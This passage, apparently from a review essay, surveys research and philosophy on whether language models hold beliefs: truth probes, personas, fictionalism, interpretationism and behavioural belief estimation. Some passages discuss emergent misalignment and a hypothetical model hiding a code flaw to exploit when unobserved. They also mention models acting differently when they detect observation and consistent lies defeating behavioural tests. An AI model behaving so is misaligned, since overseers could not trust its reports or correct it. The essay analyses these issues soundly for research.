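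Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the model already contains historical figures as roles, and that a prompt or a few hundred examples select one without changing how the model represents the facts. This would explain why the output changes much more than the readings. Emergent misalignment may instead change how the model connects harm, authority and truth. As evidence, they note that it rotated the truth direction further than ordinary character training did (cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.58, compared with 0.82 at the same layer). However, Open Character Training rotated it further still, to 0.40, so the rotation does not explain why misalignment changed the readings most.

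The amount of training does not explain the difference either. When both kinds of Llama model were trained on 7,049 examples, the truth reading rose by 0.44 in the misaligned models and 0.17 in the character-trained ones. Denials of documented atrocities, which are factual claims, shifted at least as much as claims that are partly value judgments, such as that Stalin was a great leader. This eases the more serious worry that the probe might be registering approval rather than belief. The behavioral results are less informative, because the misaligned models also defended ordinary factual errors whose truth readings had hardly moved, so some of their apparent conviction may just be a general tendency to defend claims.

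### Readings that follow the character

Other experiments found much larger changes during role-play. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B scripts in which an assistant gradually comes to claim that it is conscious or even divine. They measured the model's activations on yes-or-no answers along a factuality direction. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions related to the conversation reversed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A science fiction story on a similar subject had a much weaker effect.

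Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes. Their results may differ from the Darwin results partly because the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?", a question about conscious experience, depends on who "you" is, while the existence of the aether does not depend on the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues also took their measurements on the assistant's own answers, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used statements in the user's message. But Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the assistant's turn, so this difference cannot be the whole explanation.

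How a probe is trained also affects whose belief it tracks. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used characters such as an astronomer who follows Ptolemy and denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. They collected true answers from the default assistant and false ones from the character, then placed both after the prompt that sets up the character. A probe that tracks the default assistant's belief should still rank the true answers higher.

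In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that asks the model whether it has just lied had an AUROC of 0.90 when each answer followed its original prompt. When the character's prompt came before both answers, the AUROC fell to 0.33, meaning the probe usually rated the character's falsehoods as more truthful than the true answers. Further tests suggested that many probes partly track whether an answer follows instructions or is likely in context. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer wrongly, and it reached 0.98 even with the character's prompt.

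The default assistant's view can therefore still be decoded while the model plays the astronomer, but the researchers did not test whether the model uses this information. They also kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so the probe could be reading the network's representation of the facts rather than anything specific to the assistant.

### The assistant as a character

The default assistant may itself be a character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining because predicting what people write requires representing what they believe and want. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to it. The network is then something like an author. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as one would to a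 character in a story, even if it is risky to attribute them to the network.

On this account, a probe might read either the author's own view or the author's representation of what the current character believes. In Marks and colleagues' example, a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake or may share it. A reading of "false" would suggest that the author knows the statement is wrong, but only if the probe reads the author's view. For the Assistant, the two views usually agree, so ordinary true-or-false questions cannot show which one a probe reads. Role-play can separate them, much as a story can separate Anna's belief about the cup's color from its real color.

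It is unclear how much there is to the network besides the characters it produces. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters, or another humanlike character might be playing the Assistant. They discuss these mainly as views about agency, but the question also arises for beliefs. A network without goals could still use a fact about the Sun to predict text. Whether it would then believe that fact depends on whether prediction counts as the kind of action that a belief should guide.

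The boundary around the Assistant is also blurry, because the Assistant's preferences can influence text that the model writes as the user. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin flip in which heads meant that the assistant would get a task it preferred. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, while the pretrained model typically treated the two as about equally likely. The Assistant's beliefs might also influence such text, but the test covered only preferences.

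### Whether the model knows more than its character

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether a chatbot can know things that its default character does not, as an author can with a fictional character. Researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents that described a mistake Qwen3 supposedly makes and made clear that it was a mistake. In one case, the mistake was denying that lipoic acid helps a certain enzyme work.

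If the network predicts what its character would say, it should repeat the error when the system prompt identifies it as Qwen3, but not when the prompt identifies it as Claude. If the network simply is Qwen3 and uses all the information it has learned, it should answer correctly under both prompts.

When the error was harmless, the model usually gave the false answer more often if the prompt identified it as Qwen3, and most often if the prompt asked it to role-play as Qwen3. It was much less likely to adopt harmful errors, such as the belief that a toxic nickel compound forms only at high temperatures. When the researchers put documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 had the false belief but did not itself act on it.

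Another experiment taught the model facts from 2025 and that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model that accurately predicts how Qwen3 would answer should claim not to know those facts when it answers as Qwen3. The model declined to answer because of the cutoff in 5% of cases when the prompt identified it as Qwen3 and 2% when it identified it as Claude. When it was explicitly asked to role-play as Qwen3, the rate was 17%. Before the model had learned the facts, the rates were between 36% and 56%, so whether the network had learned them mattered far more than what its character was supposed to know.

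The researchers conclude that the model is somewhat like a predictor, but that describing it as just Qwen3 mostly works better. A prompt that begins "You are Qwen3" could also explain the modest predictor effect, because it could work as an instruction to imitate the Qwen3 described in the documents. The researchers scored only the model's answers. A probe could have shown whether the network still represented lipoic acid correctly while giving the wrong answer, as one would expect of an author who knows better.

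### Three candidates for a mind

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of these entities, if any, should count as a mind and so as having beliefs. They report two objections by Chalmers to the most obvious answers. One is that the model itself is an abstract object that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. The other, against a copy of the model on particular hardware, is that one conversation can move between servers and one server can process many conversations at once. A *virtual instance* avoids these problems because it is the model running on one conversation, wherever the computation takes place.

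The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for any lasting mind to exist, because only the transcript and the weights carry over. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries over much more. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 can draw on 8 heads in each of 80 layers at 100 earlier tokens. That makes 64,000 connections, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers. Some of these vectors carry states that resemble beliefs or intentions. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and attention carried this plan forward until Claude reached the word.

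Birch could reply that these vectors add no information. As Beckmann and Butlin point out, another server running the same model can rebuild them almost exactly by reprocessing the transcript. Attention does, however, add a causal link, in which one internal state directly shapes later ones. The dispute is therefore about whether a lasting mind needs only this kind of link or must also carry forward something that the text and the weights do not already determine.

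If a different model takes over halfway through the rhyme, it receives the words but not the plan, so it might end the line with "habit" instead. Chalmers would still count this as one continuing individual, which he calls a thread. Beckmann and Butlin think the conversation then contains two minds, one after the other.

Their other two candidates depend on personas. Researchers have found *persona vectors*, directions in activation space that change a model's character in almost any context. In emergent misalignment, narrow training seems to push the model along one such direction, which would explain why it affects so many unrelated topics. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while models played 275 roles, from librarian to demon, and found that a few directions captured most of the variation, with four accounting for 70% in Gemma 2 27B. The main direction ran from roles similar to the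 assistant to fantastical ones.

Beckmann and Butlin think that this space may contain distinct regions into which a model tends to settle, each corresponding to a coherent persona. Besides the assistant, they suggest an "evil" persona and one they call Aura, which claims to be conscious. The three views differ on what happens when a persona changes within a conversation or appears in several:

| View | The assistant turns into Aura during a conversation | Aura appears in two conversations |
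|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | One mind changes its character | Two minds |
| Instance-persona | A second mind replaces the first | Two minds |
| Model-persona | A second mind replaces the first | One mind |

Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona lasts through a conversation by editing the keys and values that Qwen 3 32B had stored for its earlier replies as Aura, leaving the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it. The model's current persona therefore depends partly on its earlier internal states.

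In another test, while the model read the user's messages, its position between the assistant and Aura was almost the same whichever persona was writing the replies. The persona may therefore be inactive while the user is speaking, so researchers have reason to probe a persona's beliefs in its own replies. Both experiments were small and used only one model.

The instance-persona view gives each mind a coherent set of beliefs and values, but when the persona changes, the new mind starts out with access to everything the old one took in. Phineas Gage's personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain, yet most people think he remained the same person, partly because he kept his memories. The model-persona view fits the reaction of a user who loses an account, gets the same model to produce Aura again and feels that the same individual has returned. But if one user convinces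 Aura of something and another convinces it of the opposite, a single mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times.

The model-persona view also requires the regions to have real boundaries, and there is still little evidence that they do. If training eventually left only the assistant's region, the view would imply that each model has one mind, much like the view that Chalmers rejected.

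Neither persona view attributes a belief about the Sun to the character Aristotle. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles, partly because Sturgeon and colleagues found that historical roles hardly changed the truth readings. On their account, the assistant persona is usually still present and is playing the role of Aristotle.

### Characters without beliefs of their own

*Fictionalism about Personas* argues that not even the assistant has beliefs. It contrasts three views of what happens when a model takes on a persona. Realists hold that the model really has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism, arguing that realism cannot explain how training would produce the mental states and that simulationism, taken literally, raises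 difficult conceptual questions.

For a fictionalist, a model's Aristotle character believes that the Sun orbits the Earth only in the sense that Sherlock Holmes lives in London. It is true in the story, so there is no need to find a state in the network that is Aristotle's belief. To write Aristotle's lines, the network needs a representation of what he would say, and a probe may find it, but that representation is a property of the model writing the character. The paper therefore urges interpretability researchers to distinguish properties of the model from those of its characters. The model may still have beliefs of its own, including that the Earth orbits the Sun.

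The Darwin experiments fit this view well, since the character's errors hardly affected the truth readings. Emergent misalignment is harder to describe as only a new character, because the truth readings changed in that case. A fictionalist could reply that the training changed the author along with the story.

The assistant is also an unusual fictional character because its lines have real consequences. Holmes can only buy a fictional train ticket, but an assistant with access to a booking system can buy a real one. If it chooses the train because of a state that represents the last flight as full, that state guides a real action. A fictionalist can accept this and attribute the belief to the model. The fictionalist and the realist then disagree about whether the assistant has the belief too.

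## Beliefs inferred from behavior, without an internal location

When an assistant books a train because the last flight is full, a user can explain and predict its choice without knowing anything about its activations. Some philosophers think a system has beliefs whenever such explanations work well enough, which would make the search for an internal location unnecessary. Others think the search is worthwhile but should follow a careful study of behavior.

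### Beliefs as good explanations

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. For them, a good explanation of behavior makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, because we can tell when the apple has this desire only from the fall itself. If we say that a friend buys coffee because she wants some, we can also predict that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow. Atomic physics might predict her behavior more accurately, but nobody could use it to decide whether to offer her a cup.

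People can be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone who talked with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for an hour might conclude that it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald think that person would be mistaken, because treating the program as a lookup table better predicts its behavior, including its errors.

Some interpretationists think it is useful to attribute beliefs to modern language models. If a user says that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a description of Lu, a model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation based on the model's training and weights would be correct but too complicated to use. It is much easier to predict these answers by assuming that the model believes what the user said and has general beliefs about professors. The assumption can be useful even when the model makes something up. If it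 invents a job for Lu at Harvard, one can predict that it will also put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model contradicted itself whenever anyone asked about Lu, the assumption would stop being useful, and an interpretationist would stop attributing the belief.

In Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) version, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

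Neither version requires a neuron or direction that corresponds to the belief. Lederman and Mahowald also argue that better interpretability would not undermine the case for beliefs in language models, just as better neuroscience does not undermine it for people. Their argument depends partly on expecting explanations from interpretability to remain too complicated to replace explanations based on beliefs, and so far they mostly have. ELIZA fails their test because a simple mechanical explanation predicts its behavior better. If researchers found a mechanical explanation of a language model that was just as simple and accurate, explaining the model's behavior by its beliefs would lose its advantage too.

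### Belief as a pattern on the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion from dispositionalism. He argues that what someone believes depends only on relatively superficial facts about them, such as how they would act, what they would consciously experience and what they would infer, and not on the structure of their brain. On the purely behavioral version of this view, even a solid block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it somehow always acted like a person who believes this.

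Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert consists in a pattern of behavior and feeling. The brain produces the behavior, but someone with a very different brain could have the same trait. Schwitzgebel thinks people care about beliefs because they care about similar patterns. For example, someone who asks what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees wants to know whether she would like them as a present or would quietly judge a person wearing them. Defining belief by a particular architecture would also tie it to the details of human biology, which seems a poor way to start asking whether machines have beliefs.

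Schwitzgebel's full account of belief includes conscious experience, so a language model does not easily qualify. To avoid settling whether models are conscious, he introduces *belief\**, pronounced "belief-star", which drops that requirement. A model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, uses the fact when it is relevant, and rarely denies it. He thought that GPT-4, a 2023 model, might meet this standard for Paris, because it was hard to talk out of its answer, but not for cobalt's position in the periodic table. Chalmers has proposed a similar term, "quasi-belief", for whatever an interpreter could attribute to a system from its behavior.

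In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists commit themselves to more detail about the mind than anyone has established. For example, they must say which representation caused a particular action. If someone gets up to fetch a beer, the cause could be a representation that there is beer in the fridge, in the fridge door, or in the usual place. A dispositionalist doesn't have to choose, since the person is disposed to act as if all of these were true. If Schwitzgebel is right that belief requires no such choice, the argument by Ramsey and colleagues against beliefs in distributed networks fails.

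In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel promised to abandon dispositionalism if researchers ever found the architectural structure that a person has when they believe, for instance, that their daughter is at school. The later argument about personality traits seems to weaken the case for abandoning dispositionalism after such a discovery, because finding the brain structure behind extraversion would not make extraversion a brain structure.

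### Behaving alike for different reasons

Representationalists reply that what produces the behavior matters. In *Against dispositionalism*, the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation. They hold that general facts about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what this relation is. On this view, two systems could behave alike even though only one has the belief.

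Deception makes the reply more pressing for language models. In a reconstructed version, two models review the same computer program and report that it is safe. One has found no flaw, while the other has found one and is hiding it to use later. Both answer every follow-up question the same way. A representationalist can say that they have different beliefs because their internal states differ.

A dispositionalist can agree that their beliefs differ, because the two models would behave differently in other circumstances. The second model would exploit the flaw if it expected nobody to notice, while the first would not. If the models would behave alike in every possible circumstance, a strict behaviorist would conclude that they have the same beliefs. The example is therefore consistent with dispositionalism, but it shows a practical limit of behavioral tests. An evaluator can observe only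 some of a model's dispositions, and a deceptive model would try to hide the important ones.

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's behavior considerably, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a single agent might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. The same outputs could support either reply.

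### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their behavior. They looked for a single number *z* between 0 and 1 that could account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient is ill, that degree should affect the probability it states, the tests it recommends and the bets it accepts.

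The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's age, medical history and other details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to discover who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs, shown here for kidney disease.

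| Kind of output | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | The probability that the patient has the disease |
| Choice among five categories | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
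| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

The last three examples should all lead to the same decision. Someone who thinks the probability is above 20% should screen the patient and accept the bet, as long as they care only about the average result.

With enough flexibility, a single number could encode any set of answers, so Smolin and Wilder restricted how *z* could affect them. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

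$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here *a_j* = 1 means "yes", and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Because β is positive, a higher *z* makes "yes" more likely. For example, if α is 2.77 and β is 2, the model recommends screening 94% of the time when *z* is 0.5, half the time when *z* is 0.2, and 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1. The researchers fixed the scale of *z* by assuming that the stated probability equals *z* on average.

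They fitted these curves on some cases and tested them on others. In one test they estimated *z* from the probability and the two ratings, then used it to predict the 13 decisions. In another they did the reverse. They measured success with the concordance index, a version of AUROC for outputs that can take more than two values. Random guessing scores 0.5, as with AUROC.

For the strongest of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. For the strongest models, they stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the curves on two areas and tested them on the third, or left out one way of framing the decision, such as the bets. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

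Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. The stated probability predicted the behavior of weaker models less well. Those models also responded differently to equivalent decisions, often needing a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

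Smolin and Wilder also tested how beliefs change while a model reasons, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per area, they had the model write five pieces of reasoning, then continue each one five times and give a probability each time. On average, differences between the five initial pieces explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case. A model could therefore reach different beliefs from the same evidence in two conversations because it happened to reason differently.

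In a further experiment, the researchers predicted some of a model's outputs from others. They generally did better when both outputs followed the same reasoning, but often still had some success when the reasoning differed. This suggests that the model brings similar views to each conversation and also develops views within it. The comparison gives a partial, measurable answer to whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation.

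The study is good evidence that one degree of belief can summarize a strong model's answers in these situations, but it doesn't show that the network contains a corresponding state. In the main experiment, each of the 16 outputs came from a response to a separate prompt, so no single set of activations produced them all. The responses shared the model's weights and the description of the case, but the network could have computed a new estimate each time, with one mechanism or with several that usually agree.

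Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so it may often have written down an estimate and then based its decision on that estimate. The belief would then be partly in the activations and partly in the written reasoning. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

Coherent answers might also seem too weak a test of belief. A simple medical calculator could estimate a patient's risk and apply the right rule to each of the 16 questions, and a single number would predict its answers perfectly. Yet few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could reply that the calculator handles only one narrow set of circumstances, while the language models were also coherent about werewolves and social science. But the study covers only isolated choices about yes-or-no facts, and the researchers want to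 test other kinds of task.

### Predictable choices, less reliable reasons

A model can state its degree of belief accurately and still give the wrong reason for a decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested this with choices between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each drug had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence (how easily patients keep taking it), and neither was better in every respect. They tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, with and without extended reasoning.

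From each model's earlier choices, they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute *f*:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,p = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *d* is how many levels better A is on that attribute, and β is the attribute's weight. Suppose drug A is two levels better on efficacy and one level worse on safety, and the weights are 1 and 1.5. Efficacy then contributes 2 and safety −1.5, so if nothing else matters, the model chooses A about 62% of the time. Efficacy is the main driver, even though safety has the larger weight.

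This formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute the models named as most important was the main driver only 61.0% of the time. Their answers were not random, since when the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases. Some of the mismatches were close calls. The named attribute differed from the main driver 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, compared with 11% where they were farthest apart.

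The remaining mismatches could mean that the formula was wrong and the model was right about its own reasons. To check this, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the descriptions of both options in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. The formula was therefore better than the model at identifying what affected the decision.

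Freedman and Toni call this a weak form of superficial belief that applies only to the decision at hand. They measured something arguably closer to a set of priorities than to a belief about the world, although one could describe it as a belief about which attributes matter. The result limits the use of self-reports. A strong model's stated probability is a good guide to its other answers, as Smolin and Wilder found, but a model's stated reason may not reliably show why it made a particular choice.

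The experiment also shows that researchers can intervene when studying behavior, as well as observe. Freedman and Toni changed the prompt, much as interpretability researchers change activations, and found evidence about causes without examining the network's internals.

### Why internal findings need behavioral tests

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should start with behavior even if they plan to look inside the network later. Their worry that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance is part of what they call the *ecological critique*, the view that researchers must observe a system in the range of environments where it operates to identify its mental states.

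The model for this approach is a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who studied the relation between brains and behavior. One of its examples is weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realized only when they watched the fish hunt that such signals mainly serve communication, while prey produce signals that affect a small part of the body. They then tested these localized signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

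Friedman and Duede treat a conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Suppose a user insists that the capital of France is Lyon, and then the model is asked to plan a visit to the French parliament. This would be a more severe test of the model's belief about Paris than asking it to name the capital.

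In an experiment, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, in this case between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue, read about it or did research. Afterward, both their stated views and their choices had often changed. Anyone deciding whether to trust a model in long conversations could use this result without knowing whether the model has beliefs.

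Behavioral testing has its own limits. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave differently in an untested context, and they welcome the caution this requires. They also mention that a model may change its behavior when it detects that it is being observed. This problem is more serious because adding tests does not help if the model recognizes all of them as tests.

Friedman and Duede report that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing that findings from inside a network are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a module that constrains what the brain does but plays no direct part in its neural circuits. Researchers who recorded only neurons firing would never find the module, although they would need it to explain how the brain works. Friedman and Duede don't fully agree. They think interpretability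 research is worth pursuing but will not be the largest part of the explanation.

The imagined module is a weak argument when applied to language models. A network's output probabilities depend only on its input, weights and calculations, and researchers with access to the model can record all of these, including anything comparable to the module. The stronger argument is that even a complete record may be impossible to interpret, because the numbers aren't labeled to show which of them amount to a belief.

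### What behavior leaves open

Behavior can also be hard to interpret, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same choices. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has probability *p* of being ill and considers a missed case *c* times as bad as an unnecessary test. The doctor should order the test if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times c > 1$$

A doctor who puts the odds of illness at 1 to 4 and sets *c* at 5 gets 1.25 and orders the test. So does a doctor who puts the odds at 1 to 8 and sets *c* at 10. If the second doctor always gives half the odds the first does and cares twice as much about missed cases, the two will make the same decision about every patient, so no one can tell from their decisions alone what either believes.

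Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by stating the costs and asking for a probability. But a model could still give missed cases more weight than the prompt specifies, and the probability it states could be dishonest. In their betting results, a weaker model that is reluctant to bet may be incoherent or risk-averse, and they take no position on which.

In an online post about the psychology of language models, Wilder accepts that strange enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behavior. Wilder therefore compares the system with a rational agent that believes roughly what it should, given its information. This rules out most of the strange interpretations, and some standard of this kind seems unavoidable. But it helps least when safety researchers suspect that a model has unusual goals or is hiding what it knows. If a model told a consistent lie in all 16 outputs, Smolin and Wilder's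 method would probably attribute the false belief to it.

Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are in a better position here than interpretationists. Like Herrmann and Levinstein, they point out that behavioral evidence is limited, while "we have perfect internal access to LLMs." They acknowledge that agents now provide much richer behavior by writing and testing software over many steps. But they doubt that this settles the matter, because users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have given the agents a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

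Internal access is most valuable when a model's outputs are least trustworthy, as with the Llama model that lied about Paris. But researchers still need behavioral evidence. In the flight experiment, they had to change the models' decodable beliefs and observe the resulting recommendations to learn that some of those beliefs had little effect. Many models also can't be studied internally by the public. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek V3.2, but not those of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's study, so outside researchers have to infer its beliefs from its behavior.

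Smolin and Wilder suggest that behavioral studies can specify what interpretability researchers should look for. With an open model, researchers could train a probe to predict *z* from the activations, change the state it reads, and repeat all 16 questions. If the probability, the bets and the screening decisions all shifted by the amounts the fitted curves predict, that state would be a strong candidate for the belief's location. If only some shifted, *z* would more likely summarize several separate processes. Schwitzgebel could still call the overall pattern a belief\*, but a monitor that read only one of those processes could miss a change in the others.
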